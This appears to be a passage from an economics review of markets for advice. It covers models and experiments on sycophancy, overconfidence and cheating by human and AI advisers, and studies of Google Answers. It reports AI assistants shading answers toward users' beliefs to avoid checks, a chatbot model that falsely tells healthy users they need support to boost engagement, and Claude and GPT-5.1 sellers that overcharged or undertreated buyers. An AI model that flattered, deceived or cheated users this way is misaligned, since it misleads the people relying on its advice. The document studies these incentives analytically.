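Sometimes the buyer's opinion sets the adviser's pay directly, rather than through return visits. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied workers whose supervisors evaluate them subjectively. The firm rewards good evaluations to encourage workers to put effort into finding things out. But the supervisor can judge a report only against their own view, so a worker who can guess that view gains by moving the report toward it. Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep the worker honest, even though the worker then has less reason to make an effort.

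An AI service paid according to user satisfaction is in much the same position as the worker. If a user writes that she can't wait to resign, the service can easily guess her view. A flat fee, like the firm's decision to drop incentive pay, removes the reward for pleasing her but also the reward for thorough work, so the service is again tempted to skimp.

Economists disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. *"Yes Men", Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (2000) argues that a well-designed contract can achieve the best outcome without it. Block (2001), in his *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that firms that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the lasting problem is in government. Block's argument works for a firm that loses money from its own bad information. With AI advice, the user bears the loss and the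 seller benefits from the user's approval, so the seller loses customers to competitors only if users connect a failed business with the advice they received. Basing payment on verification instead of the user's opinion would help, but the outcome of a career decision usually comes too late for that.

### Buyers who check only surprising answers

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show that sycophancy can arise even when nobody rewards agreement. They start with how companies promote AI. A company may advertise that its assistant answers 96% of graduate-level mathematics questions correctly, but that is weak evidence of how well it handles taxes or a catering business. The company wants the assistant to look just as reliable on those subjects, and the user must judge its reliability partly from the answer itself.

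The question in their model has a numerical answer. The user and the assistant start from the same expectation, which stands for what the user already thinks and has told the assistant. The assistant then receives some imperfect evidence, and its honest answer is

expectation + β × (evidence − expectation)

where β is between 0 and 1 and is higher when the evidence is more precise. Cheng and Reshidi call its value for an assistant as good as advertised the advertised precision, and its true value on the user's topic, when this is lower, the domain precision. In their numerical example these are 0.97 and 0.3.

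To apply those values to the catering plan, suppose the woman expects sales of $5,000 a month and the evidence points to $1,000. An assistant as good as advertised would answer $1,120. The weaker assistant, if honest, would answer $3,800, because it gives its poor evidence little weight. Since honest answers from a weak assistant stay close to what the user expected, answers far from that expectation look like a sign of reliability.

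The company chooses in advance, when it trains the assistant, how the weaker version will turn its assessments into answers. The user knows this rule but not which version she is using. After seeing the answer, she may check it, and a check reveals the truth. The company wants her to be as confident as possible, on average, that the assistant is as good as advertised. It earns nothing for agreement and pays nothing for a check as such. Its loss has three parts:

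loss = D(Q, P) + D₀ × E[α] + E[α × (answer − honest assessment)²] ÷ 2v

The first part measures how far the weaker assistant's overall pattern of answers, Q, differs from the advertised assistant's pattern, P. In the second part, α is the probability of a check and D₀ is the average damage that a check does to the company's reputation when the answer is honest. A check does some damage even then, because a weaker assistant's answers tend to be further from the truth than the advertised assistant's would be. The third part is the extra damage when a check exposes a distorted answer, and v is the uncertainty that an assistant as good as advertised would still have.

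Honest reporting is never the company's best policy, however the user checks, because a small distortion in the right direction makes the answers look more like the advertised assistant's, while the damage from exposure grows only with the square of the distortion.

If the user checks every answer with the same probability, the company's best policy is to exaggerate how far each answer is from what she expects. It multiplies every difference by the same factor, which shrinks as she checks more often but always stays above 1. The table applies the formula to the catering forecast.

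| How the user checks | Stretch factor | Sales forecast |
|---|---|---|
| (Honest answer, for comparison) | 1.00 | $3,800 |
| Never | 1.80 | $2,840 |
| One answer in four, at random | 1.19 | $3,570 |
| Every answer | 1.06 | $3,730 |
| Surprising answers more often | Below 1 for most answers | Usually between $3,800 and $5,000 |

The last row is different because the user accepts answers close to her expectation and looks into those that are far from it. Each check hurts the weaker assistant, so answers that attract fewer checks become more valuable to the company. When advertised precision is close to 1, the company in effect chooses the answer that minimises

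probability of a check × (remaining uncertainty + distortion²)

where the remaining uncertainty is the weaker assistant's own. A small move toward the user's view lowers the probability of a check immediately and adds very little distortion. The company therefore shades the answer toward what she already believes, although her agreement is worth nothing to it.

In Cheng and Reshidi's example, the chance of a check rises from zero, for an answer that matches the user's expectation, to one in four for a very surprising answer. The best policy is then sycophantic for about 85% of assessments and exaggerates the most surprising ones, where the chance of a check has levelled off. If that chance began to rise only farther from the user's expectation, the sycophantic answers would also be farther from it.

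The 85% is not an estimate of how often real assistants are sycophantic. When the advertised precision is 0.97 and the delivered precision is 0.3, a single check of an honest answer lowers the log odds that the assistant is as good as advertised by 9.6 on average, enough to turn even odds into less than one in ten thousand. Checks on business advice are rarely so decisive. Cheng and Reshidi argue that a less reliable check would weaken the evidence but not remove the motive to avoid scrutiny. The result also depends on the gap in precision. If the delivered precision is 0.3 and a user switches abruptly from never checking to always checking, their simplest condition guarantees some sycophancy only when the advertised precision is above roughly 0.77.

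The theory also predicts that sycophancy varies by topic. As advertised precision approaches 1, sycophancy spreads to almost every answer in the range where checking rises with surprise. But it fades on topics where the assistant is nearly as good as advertised, and on topics where it knows almost nothing. In the second case, its honest answers cluster so tightly around the user's view that it has to exaggerate to look competent. At high advertised precision, the assistant shades its answers more heavily on topics where its remaining uncertainty is large compared with the spread of its honest answers.

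Cheng and Reshidi cite work by Çelebi and colleagues in which models adopted a wrong answer from a self-described expert more often on international law than on elementary mathematics. This shows that sycophancy varies by topic, but it doesn't show that differences in checking are the cause.

Competition is part of the problem in this theory because users choose the assistant they think is best, which makes the company care about its reputation. More checking helps only if it doesn't depend on the answer. Cheng and Reshidi correctly conclude that no pattern of checking makes the assistant honest, but in their example, checking every answer leaves an exaggeration of only 6%. A user who checked welcome and unwelcome answers at the same rate would remove the motive for sycophancy and, if she checked often, most of the exaggeration too.

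Pricing could affect how users check advice. Someone who pays for each second opinion will probably save it for answers she doubts, which is the pattern that leads to sycophancy. A subscriber to two services can compare them on every question at no extra charge. Cheng and Reshidi take the user's checking as given, so their results don't show whether prices have this effect.

Their result seems to contradict Gentzkow and Shapiro, who found that a concern for reputation is enough to make an adviser agree with the buyer, but the two results concern different kinds of question. On a yes-or-no question, a weak adviser's errors make it contradict the buyer too often, so it hides its weakness by agreeing. When the buyer wants an estimate, a weak adviser's honest answers stay too close to the buyer's view, so it hides its weakness by moving its estimate further away. If the woman rarely checks anything,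 an adviser could tell her too readily that she should quit and also give her a sales forecast that is too far from her own.

### Gaining engagement with bad news

In all four theories, the adviser has an incentive to please the buyer by matching the buyer's beliefs, so a pessimist would hear that her plan will fail. None of the theories deals with praise, although a taste for praise would work much like a taste for confirmation. A seller that profits from longer conversations may gain by contradicting the user.

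*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models an emotional-support chatbot that earns a fixed amount whenever a user engages with it. The user needs support with probability p and engages only if she thinks the probability is at least x, so if p is below x, she won't engage without further information. The chatbot can detect whether she needs support, and its developer decides in advance how often it will report this truthfully.

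The most profitable policy is to tell every user who needs support that she does, and to tell some users who are fine the same thing. The share of healthy users it misleads is

p(1 − x) ÷ [(1 − p)x]

which is just low enough for the message to remain believable. If p is 0.3 and x is 0.6, the chatbot misleads 29% of the users who are fine, and half of all users engage. With truthful reports, only the 30% who need support would do so.

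Pahuja and colleagues conclude that the deception increases engagement without making users worse off. This is true if the alternative is no chatbot. With their payoffs, the user in the example gets 0.42 on average both without a chatbot and with a deceptive one. But she would get 0.54 with a truthful chatbot, so the deception takes away the whole benefit of the information.

The user thought she was probably fine and is told that she isn't, so the misreporting is neither flattery nor agreement. Charging for each conversation or message would directly reward it. The same incentive could lead a chatbot to tell the woman with the catering plan that her situation is more complicated than she realises and that she needs several more sessions.

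In the model, the chatbot has no rivals and the user never learns the truth later. Her knowledge of herself is what limits the deception. If she can judge her own state correctly 80% of the time, and the message has to convince even users who feel fine, the share of healthy users the chatbot can mislead falls from 29% to 7%.

### Whether buyers discount flattery

Buyers who know that an adviser flatters can allow for it, just as a reader who knows that a restaurant critic gives everyone an extra star can take one off. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) use this idea to explain why, in their experiment, advice from a sycophantic chatbot brought users with opposite leanings closer together.

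In this theory, the chatbot's message is its honest evidence plus a push in the direction the user already leans. The user doesn't know the exact size of the push, but she knows the average and subtracts it. If chatbots add 10 percentage points on average and one gives her plan a 60% chance, she treats this as evidence for 50%. Two users who lean in opposite directions then learn from the same evidence, and on average the flattery doesn't distort their decisions.

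This protection has limits even within the model. If a chatbot adds 20 points when the user expects 10, she treats the extra 10 as real evidence. A naive user who underestimates the usual push also ends up too close to her original view. And because the size of the push varies, she has to give all advice less weight. If her own belief and the chatbot's evidence are equally uncertain, she would give the evidence half the weight when she knows the size of the push, but only a third when the push is as uncertain as the evidence. She isn't misled on average, but she learns less from the advice she paid for.

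Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, reach a less reassuring conclusion. They simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question and the chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. With some probability, the chatbot picks the evidence that best supports that opinion, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of two true facts at random. Chandra and colleagues counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer.

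Users who took every reply to be impartial were misled more often than with an impartial chatbot at every sycophancy rate above zero. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, they were misled in half of all conversations. Informed users, who knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and estimated its sycophancy rate as they went along, were misled far less often. They were still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot when the rate was between 10% and 50%. At higher rates, they easily detected the flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. Limiting the chatbot to true facts made it better at misleading informed users, probably because selective evidence is harder to detect than invention. They were then misled more often than with an impartial chatbot at every rate from 20% upward.

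The two results are compatible because a user can be right to trust a chatbot on average and still be badly misled in an unlucky conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann ask whether flattery shifts the average decision of users who know how much chatbots usually flatter. Chandra and colleagues ask how often a long conversation leaves a user nearly certain of something false.

Probability theory also limits the size of the second effect. An informed user who starts at even odds will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small increase could affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users. For a typical paying customer, the loss of information in Conlon and Schwardmann's model is probably the more common harm.

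Neither result shows that sellers would stop flattering if buyers discounted their advice. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's theory, readers know how the paper slants its stories and buy it because they enjoy them. Buyers also understand the seller's policy in Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory and in Cheng and Reshidi's, and the distortion persists because a weak adviser would look worse by being honest. Scepticism reduces the incentive to flatter only to the extent that it makes customers less likely to return. If it lowered the return rate after a pleasing answer from 0.8 to 0.75 in the repeat-sale example, the gain from pleasing would fall from 83 cents to 33, and candour would be more profitable once detection exceeded 6.7%.

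## Laboratory markets in advice, with human and AI sellers

Economists can test the theory of expert sellers by building small markets in which they set the costs, know what every buyer needs and can see when a seller cheats. Dulleck et al. did this in 2011 with 936 students, who traded in groups of four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds. The students earned 14 euros on average for a session of about 90 minutes.

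Erlei and Meub's example uses this experiment's costs of 2 and 6 points, value of 10 and even odds of a major problem. Anyone who did not trade in a round received 1.6 points. Four points were worth one euro, so a seller who gave the cheap treatment and charged for the costly one saved a euro. After each round, buyers saw their earnings, which showed whether the treatment had worked.

The experiment had 16 versions, one for every combination of four conditions: liability, verifiability, competition and reputation. With competition, buyers could choose among all four sellers. With reputation, they could recognise a seller they had dealt with before, but they learned nothing about how that seller had treated others.

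### Human sellers

With these numbers, the theory predicts no trade if there is neither liability nor verifiability, and full trade with honest treatment if there is either. The table shows the results without competition or reputation. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved. Undertreatment is measured as a share of sales to buyers with major problems, and overcharging as a share of sales to buyers with minor ones.

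| Rule | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | Impossible |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible | 75% |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible | Impossible |

Liability worked roughly as predicted, but verifiability made almost no difference. Verifiability was predicted to make sellers equalise their mark-ups, which here meant setting the two prices 4 points apart. Only about 4% of the price lists had equal mark-ups, and about 95% had a larger mark-up on the cheap treatment. The most common prices were 6 and 8. At these prices the buyer and an honest seller each earn 3 points on average, so sellers may have chosen them because they looked fair. But the seller also earns 2 points more from the cheap treatment than from the costly one.

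Equal mark-ups did not guarantee honesty either. Sellers who posted them overtreated about 40% of buyers with minor problems, although this figure is based on few sales. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 points from either treatment, while a buyer with a minor problem keeps 6 points after the cheap treatment and 2 after the costly one. A seller who dislikes earning less than the buyer can therefore choose the costly treatment, which makes their earnings equal without reducing the seller's own. Dulleck et al. think this kind of preference explains much of verifiability's failure.

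Some sellers behaved better than the theory predicted. With no rules, 27% of sellers gave every buyer the right treatment for all 16 rounds, though 13 of the 48 always gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Buyers were also more trusting than the theory assumes. In markets without liability, they averaged about 1 point a round, less than the 1.6 they would have had by staying out. After a seller undertreated them, 32% bought in the next round, compared with 57% after a treatment that worked.

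Reputation helped sellers more than buyers. Without other safeguards, letting buyers recognise sellers raised trade from 45% to 63% and reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56%. Competition lowered the average price paid from 7.08 to 5.35 and raised trade to 73%, but efficiency did not improve, because sellers still undertreated most buyers with major problems. With verifiability, however, competition raised efficiency from 16% to 34%.

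The market for AI career advice has little liability or verifiability, so it looks most like the laboratory market with no rules. Its customers are also worse informed than the students, who found out within minutes whether a treatment had worked. If the results carry over, price competition among AI companies would make advice cheaper but not much better. However, the amounts at stake were small, and students might be less willing to be honest if it meant giving up a thousand euros instead of one.

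### People buying from a language model

Erlei adapted this market for online experiments in which the seller could be a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. Buyers always chose among four sellers, each market lasted one round, and sellers without a customer earned nothing. In the first experiment, about 300 American adults acted as sellers and 305 as buyers. Buyers received $1.50 plus a bonus that depended on their results.

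In the second experiment, about 200 people faced each of three versions of the model, and participants received $2 plus a bonus. The versions differed in whether the model's instructions included records of earlier markets. All three sets of instructions told the model to maximise the income of a real person, who would receive its earnings. Buyers knew the model was acting for someone else and made one decision under each rule.

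With no rules, 66% of buyers bought from human sellers, but only 44% to 50% bought from the model. Their caution was justified, because the model gave every buyer the cheap treatment at the high price. Under liability, the model had to solve the problem, but it still charged everyone the high price. Only 15% to 20% of human sellers overcharged, though they faced the same incentives. Liability still removed the difference in trust, and 77% to 78% of buyers bought whether the seller was a human or the model.

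The next table compares the combined income of four buyers with that of four sellers. The model's figures come from the version without records of earlier markets. Erlei combined people's actual decisions with 1,000 random draws of which problems they had.

| Rule | Buyers, human sellers | Buyers, AI sellers | Human sellers | AI sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Verifiability | 8.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
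| Liability | 10.1 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 12.4 |

Without liability, buyers who had access to the AI sellers did worse than if they had all refused to buy, which would have earned four buyers a total of 6.4 points. Sellers earned more with the model under every rule, so a business that cared only about its income would have a reason to replace its human advisers even where this harmed its customers.

Erlei gave one version of the model 300 records of people's choices in the first experiment. Under verifiability, this version posted prices of 4 and 8, and these equal mark-ups attracted 67% of buyers, about as many as the human sellers did. It then gave all of these buyers the cheap treatment, although the costly one would have earned it just as much. A seller whose instructions mention only its own income has no particular reason to be honest when cheating earns the same.

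A third experiment let human sellers decide whether to hand their pricing and treatment decisions to the model. Most did so under every rule, and more did when they could also choose its objective. The most popular objectives were maximising the seller's own income and maximising the combined income of seller and buyer, while about 20% chose fairness between seller and buyer.

The 610 buyers in this experiment responded strongly to sellers' objectives when they could see them. With no rules, 66% bought when the sellers' chosen objectives were hidden and 80% when they were visible. The share who went to a self-interested model fell from 53% to 11% when objectives were visible, and the share who went to one that maximised combined income rose from 20% to 58%. When every model was self-interested, revealing this reduced purchases from 70% to 56%.

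Sellers still earned the most, 1.9 points each, when the model was self-interested and buyers could not see its objective. They earned 1.5 points when they chose the objective and buyers could see it. Buyers could also trust the disclosed objective because the experimenter vouched for it. Erlei points out that without regulation, buyers would probably not find a company's own statement credible.

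### Markets with simulated buyers

Erlei also used Claude as both buyer and seller, in 40 simulations for each combination of rule and objective. The simulated buyers always bought with liability and never without it. They are a poor guide to human demand, since more than 40% of people bought from the same model when there were no rules. The simulations are more informative about sellers, because they vary the objective while keeping the incentives the same.

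When given no objective or told to maximise its own income, the model overcharged whenever the liability rules allowed it. When told to care only about fairness, it charged the honest price 98% of the time. When told to maximise combined income, it overcharged 92% of the time, because a higher bill moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total.

Under verifiability, the order reversed. The model that maximised combined income was honest, because undertreatment wastes the value of a solution, while the fairness model still undertreated about half of the buyers with major problems. An instruction that sounds benevolent therefore prevents only the kinds of cheating that conflict with its stated goal.

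Erlei and Meub repeated the exercise in 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyer and seller. They simulated 600 one-round markets and then let groups of agents trade for 16 rounds. In the one-round markets with verifiability, buyers always bought from sellers with no stated objective, who charged 4 and 7 on average, and never from self-interested sellers, who charged 5 and 9. At prices of 4 and 7, sellers earn more by undertreating. The sellers charging those prices intended to do so, which meant buyers could expect 1 point, compared with 1.6 if they stayed out of the market. Prices of 5 and 9 have equal mark-ups and would have left buyers with 3 points if the sellers had been honest, but these sellers also intended to cheat.

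Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and most buyers started to trade. The table compares these markets with the 2011 student markets. Both had competition but no liability or verifiability. The prices are from the versions in which buyers could not recognise sellers.

| Seller | Average price paid | Undertreatment, sellers anonymous | Undertreatment, sellers recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
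| Students | 5.35 | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 4.66 | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, own income | 3.95 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 4.37 | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, combined income | 3.43 | 6% | 3% |

The students' behaviour was mixed, while the model cheated almost always or almost never, depending on its instructions. Repeated trade did little to deter the self-interested sellers from cheating, because buyers kept returning once prices were low enough. In the AI markets, the typical active seller served about three of the four buyers, twice as many as in the student markets, so one seller's policy affected most of the market.

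Erlei and Meub also report that buyers' combined income over 16 rounds fell from $160 to $55 when self-interested sellers were made recognisable. This drop probably has little to do with reputation. Sellers undertreated every buyer with a major problem in both versions, but buyers were luckier in the first, because the reported prices and incomes imply that about 69% of purchases there involved minor problems, against 48% in the second. The rates of cheating are therefore a safer guide to the effect of reputation than the incomes.

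Both models are now old, and newer ones may follow the same instructions differently. In these experiments, though, AI sellers' objectives affected their honesty at least as much as the pricing rules did. Companies can shape a model's objective through training as well as instructions, so changing what they charge for may have little effect unless it also changes what they train the model to do.

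### Paying for lucky predictions

In all these markets, buyers pay for a solution to a problem. Other experiments have tested what makes people willing to pay for the advice itself. In *Would you pay for transparently useless advice?*, Powdthavee and Riyanto (2015) sold predictions that could not help. The participants, 177 students in Thailand and 201 in Singapore, bet on five coin tosses. The students supplied the coins and took turns tossing them, so everyone could see the tosses were fair.

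Each participant had five sealed envelopes containing predictions. Opening one before the toss cost 10 tokens, or about 18 US cents, and opening it afterwards was free. A correct bet paid double. The experimenters varied the predictions between participants so that, however the coins fell, about half would have a correct prediction after one toss, a quarter would have two after two tosses, and so on. 23 people saw four correct predictions in a row.

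The main analysis excludes 55 participants who bought a prediction before the first toss, since they may have misunderstood the game or believed in prediction from the start. Among the others, about 9% bought the second prediction after the first had been correct, and 43% bought the fifth after four correct ones. Only 1% to 4% of people who had seen both correct and wrong predictions bought the next one. After four wrong predictions in a row, 17% bought, perhaps because some thought they could bet against the prediction.

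The 43% figure comes from ten people at most, but purchases rose with each additional correct prediction, and the pattern appeared in both countries. Students who did better on a paid test of statistics and probability were no less susceptible. Some participants may have suspected a trick, which would have made the predictions worth buying. When Powdthavee and Riyanto asked the participants in Singapore for their reasons, those who had seen four correct predictions mostly mentioned that accuracy.

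Producing these streaks required neither skill nor dishonesty. If a service gave 1,000 customers random answers to yes-or-no questions, about 62 of them would see four correct answers in a row. An AI service with millions of users will produce many such streaks by chance. A service that told everyone to start their business would also seem wise to those whose businesses did well, and the experiment suggests these customers would be more willing to pay for its next answer.

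People who bought a prediction usually followed it, and in the last three rounds they bet roughly 27% to 51% more than those who did not buy. The buyers had chosen to pay, probably because they already trusted the envelopes, so this difference does not show that paying for advice makes people take it more seriously. To test that, an experimenter would have to charge some people at random and give others the same prediction free.

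The experiment provides even less evidence about the effect of the price level. The 10 tokens were a tenth of the starting money in Thailand and a thirtieth in Singapore, and Powdthavee and Riyanto found no significant difference between the countries in how buying responded to past predictions. The two groups differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence that price doesn't matter. Some participants may also have treated an 18-cent envelope as entertainment, which fewer people would do with advice about their savings.

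### Competing to sound certain

Without a track record to go on, buyers may judge an adviser by how sure the adviser sounds. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* describes three experiments in which students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities were reasonably accurate, while the other's were too extreme. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and in the last two, confidence affected how knowledgeable they thought the advisers were. However, the students did not have to buy anything.

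Radzevick and Moore (2011), in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, studied actual sales of advice. In one experiment, advisers competed to sell, and in another, each adviser had a single customer. Advisers were overconfident in both, and overconfidence helped them sell, but they were more overconfident when they had rivals. In a third experiment, competition still increased overconfidence when some advisers were better than others.

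*Being An Expert Doesn't Make You Look Like An Expert. This Does* (2011) quotes a *New Scientist* report on Moore's research, in which volunteers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weight from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. They could see how confident each adviser was but not which weight the adviser had chosen. They preferred confident advisers and were willing to forgive a poor record.

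Advisers may overstate their confidence because they overrate their own judgement, as most people do. But Gaertig and Simmons (2023) cite research suggesting that some do it knowingly, because they expect confidence to be rewarded or fear that admitting uncertainty will hurt them. In either case, competition encourages overstatement if customers choose advisers by how confident they sound. In the credence-goods markets, by contrast, competition mainly lowered prices and barely changed the rate of cheating.

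An AI company competing for the woman with the catering plan could gain in the same way by training its model to leave out caveats. Its advice would be less candid, since an adviser's best assessment includes how uncertain it is, but not necessarily more flattering, because advice to wait can be as overconfident as advice to go ahead. The people guessing weights had no reason to hope that a stranger was heavy or light, and the buyers in the credence-goods markets had no opinion about their problem for a seller to agree with. None of these experiments measured whether an adviser moved toward the buyer's own view, so they cannot show whether confident advice would have sold better when it agreed with the buyer.

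## Field studies of websites that sold answers

From April 2002 until the end of 2006, Google Answers let people pay a stranger to research almost any question. Researchers have often studied it because its public archive shows the price each user offered, the answer and, in many cases, the user's rating. They have also studied Mahalo Answers, where anyone could compete for the fee, and Fenda and Whale, apps where users paid a named expert.

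Most users of these sites had real questions and spent their own money, unlike the students in laboratory markets. The studies measure how long the answers were, how much effort went into them and how highly people rated them. None measures flattery, so any link between price and flattery on these sites has to be inferred.

### How Google Answers worked

*Knowledge Market Design* (Chen, Ho and Kim, 2008) describes the site's rules. The user chose a price between $2 and $200 and paid Google a listing fee of 50 cents. One of about 500 freelance researchers screened by Google could then claim the question for four hours, or for eight if the price was $100 or more. Nobody else could submit a paid answer during that time. Any user could post free comments on an unclaimed question. The researcher kept 75% of the price and Google took the rest, so a $20 question earned the researcher $15 and Google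 $5.50, including the listing fee.

Google told users that a higher price would get them more work, with at least half an hour for $20 and two to four hours for $100, so the price worked like a depth tier. But the user set the price before the work began, and the researcher's fee stayed the same regardless of the answer's length, whereas under per-token pricing each extra paragraph adds to the bill.

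After reading the answer, the user could ask for clarification, rate it from one to five stars, add a tip or request a refund. Google published each researcher's average rating and number of refunds. At first, researchers kept the fee even when the user got a refund, according to *Information for Sale* (West, 2002), a librarian's account of working for the site. By the autumn of 2002, Google had changed the rule so that researchers lost the fee. West describes the user as the final judge of an answer, but *Earnings and Ratings at Google Answers* (Edelman, 2004) says that Google's staff decided whether an answer was bad enough to reverse the payment.

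Regner (2009), in *Social Preferences?*, counted only 182 refunds among 57,833 answers, or about 0.3%. Tips mattered more. After Google introduced them in October 2002, users tipped 24% of answers, and the average tip was $9.13, all of which went to the researcher. Tips averaged $2.15 across all answers, compared with an average fee of about $17.84 after commission. Roughly nine-tenths of a researcher's income therefore came from the price the user set in advance.

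### What a higher price bought

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of price by posting 100 questions on the site in 2005. They took the questions from the Internet Public Library, a free reference service, and kept only those that took their assistants 10 to 30 minutes to answer. They posted 25 questions under each of four sets of terms.

| Offer | Researcher's expected earnings | Answers analysed |
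|---|---|---|
| $20 | $15.56 | 17 |
| $30 | $23.06 | 23 |
| $20 and a promised $10 tip | $25.00 | 18 |
| $20 and a $10 tip for a satisfactory answer | $21.80 | 17 |

The expected earnings for the first two offers include the chance of an ordinary tip. In the last group, askers promised a tip with phrases such as "if I get an answer I like", so these tips are a small example of pay that depends on the asker's satisfaction.

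Sixteen graduate students trained in library reference work judged the answers without seeing the price or the researcher's name. Eight students judged each answer, scoring seven aspects, including thoroughness, source credibility and clarity, and then giving an overall mark from 1 to 5. The students also judged 125 ordinary archived answers, which covered a wider range of prices.

Across all 200 answers, each extra dollar was associated with about 13 more words and no improvement in quality. Researchers with higher average ratings wrote longer and better answers. The promise of a tip, conditional or not, had no clear effect on length or quality.

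The finding about length is uncertain because it depends on the archive, where users chose the prices themselves. Someone with a complicated question may both offer more and need a longer answer. In the 75 experimental answers, each extra dollar added an estimated 7 words, but this estimate was very imprecise. An extra $10 could plausibly have added about 500 words or removed almost 400. The experiment alone also could not rule out a modest gain in quality.

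The link with reputation did appear in the experimental answers, but the experimenters could not assign reputations at random, so highly rated researchers may have picked questions that suited them. Reputation may also be a poorer guide to personal advice than to facts. Chen and colleagues cite work by Adamic and others, who found that on Yahoo! Answers, a free site, an answerer's record predicted the user's choice of best answer more reliably for questions about programming than for questions about marriage.

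Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers who did not know how to improve an answer made it longer to show they had earned the money. This is plausible for a credence good, since users can judge an answer's length more easily than its quality. Buyers of deeper AI reasoning may mistake length for quality.

### Why another study found that price improved quality

*Predictors of answer quality in online Q&A sites* (Harper, Raban and colleagues, 2008) compared several sites and found the opposite, that paying more led to better results. According to *Study finds you get what you pay for* (2008), a University of Minnesota press release, the researchers posted 126 questions and had a panel judge the responses. Google Answers did best when they paid $10 or more, and those answers were long and full of links. At $3, it did no better than Yahoo! Answers.

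Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for the disagreement. Their own judges had professional training, while the Minnesota judges were undergraduates studying English, and people without such training tend to give longer answers higher marks. The Minnesota judges also assessed the paid answer together with the comments below it, whose writers were not paid.

Another possible reason is that a higher price makes a question more likely to get an answer. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, researchers answered at least 23 of the 25 questions priced at $30, but only about 70% of those priced at $20. The sample is small, but Regner found a similar pattern in a much larger one, where the average price was $22.84 for answered questions and $20.19 for those that expired. A study that counted a missing answer as a bad one would therefore find that higher prices improved quality, even if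 they had no effect on the quality of the answers that arrived.

Two of the three researchers behind the Google experiment returned to the dispute in *Re-examining price as a predictor of answer quality* (Jeon, Kim and Chen, 2010). *Analyzing Payment-Driven Targeted Q&A Systems* (Jan, Wang and colleagues, 2018) lists this work among the studies that found no significant effect of payment on quality.

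Mahalo provides a further test, because several people could answer the same question. Hsieh, Kraut and Hudson (2010), in *Why Pay?*, analysed 400 paid questions from the site's first months. Questions that paid $2 or more got longer answers than those that paid $1, and those that paid more than $3 got 25% more answers overall and 33% more from people with above-average ratings. But users were not significantly more likely to give the winning answer a good rating when the question paid more.

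Hsieh and colleagues conclude that money may improve the whole set of answers without improving the best one, which could help explain the Minnesota result. Users set the prices on Mahalo, so harder or more interesting questions could explain some of the differences, though the analysis adjusted for several features of each question. Even so, answer length rose with price on both sites, and neither study found that the user's chosen or official answer got better.

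The evidence on price shows little about whether answers leaned toward the user's view. Most of the Google questions asked for facts the user had no obvious stake in, such as the origin of the Easter rabbit. But one user had a thesis to defend and wanted criticism showing that Jonathan Swift was a misogynist. A researcher could have pleased that user by leaving out critics who disagree, and the rating form had no item on one-sidedness.

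### What ratings and tips rewarded

Edelman examined more than 40,000 questions and answers to find out what users valued. Longer answers received slightly higher ratings and slightly larger tips. An extra 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, was associated with only 12 cents more in tips. Ratings could do little to reward any quality in an answer, since fewer than 3% of them were below four stars.

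Experience had a clearer effect. As researchers answered more questions, they wrote longer answers with more links, and their ratings and tips rose. Edelman looked at the first ten answers of the researchers who stayed and found no sign that they had been better from the start, so they seem to have learned on the job what users liked. They could also have learned to agree with users, but Edelman did not measure agreement.

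Researchers who kept to a few subjects received higher ratings and larger tips, but earned less per hour than those who took whatever questions came up. Researchers who wanted to maximise their income therefore had reason to accept unfamiliar questions, even though users liked the results less.

People also reward length when no money is involved. In *The Thank You Study*, Mon and Janes found that librarians who wrote longer e-mail answers were more likely to receive a thank-you message. Using length alone, Adamic and others correctly predicted about 62% of the time which answer a Yahoo! Answers user would choose as best. Rewarding length does not necessarily favour flattery. If the woman with the catering plan prefers long answers, an adviser has more reason to work through her budget and less to send her a quick yes, although a long list of successful caterers would please her too.

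Tips are a form of pay that depends on the user's approval. Users tipped 7,504 of 37,971 answers from 2002 to 2004, or about 20%, according to an analysis by Rafaeli, Raban and Ravid that Chen and colleagues summarise. In Regner's later data, which cover the site's whole life, about 15% of users who received just one answer left a tip, though they had little to gain from it. Users who asked ten or more questions tipped 35% of the time, perhaps because they wanted a good reputation among researchers.

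Researchers could look up how a user had tipped in the past. Regner measured their effort in words per dollar of the price, and found that they put in more effort for users with a record of tipping once those users had asked several questions. This may explain why promised tips had no effect in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, who posted each question under a new user name, so researchers had no reason to trust the promise.

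Regner also concludes that effort rose after Google introduced tips. This conclusion depends on an adjustment for changes over time, because the unadjusted measure, words per dollar, fell from 56 to 52 as prices went up. Google had stopped paying for refunded answers at some point in the months before, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of tips. Words per dollar is also a crude measure of effort, since a researcher can raise it by pasting in long quotations.

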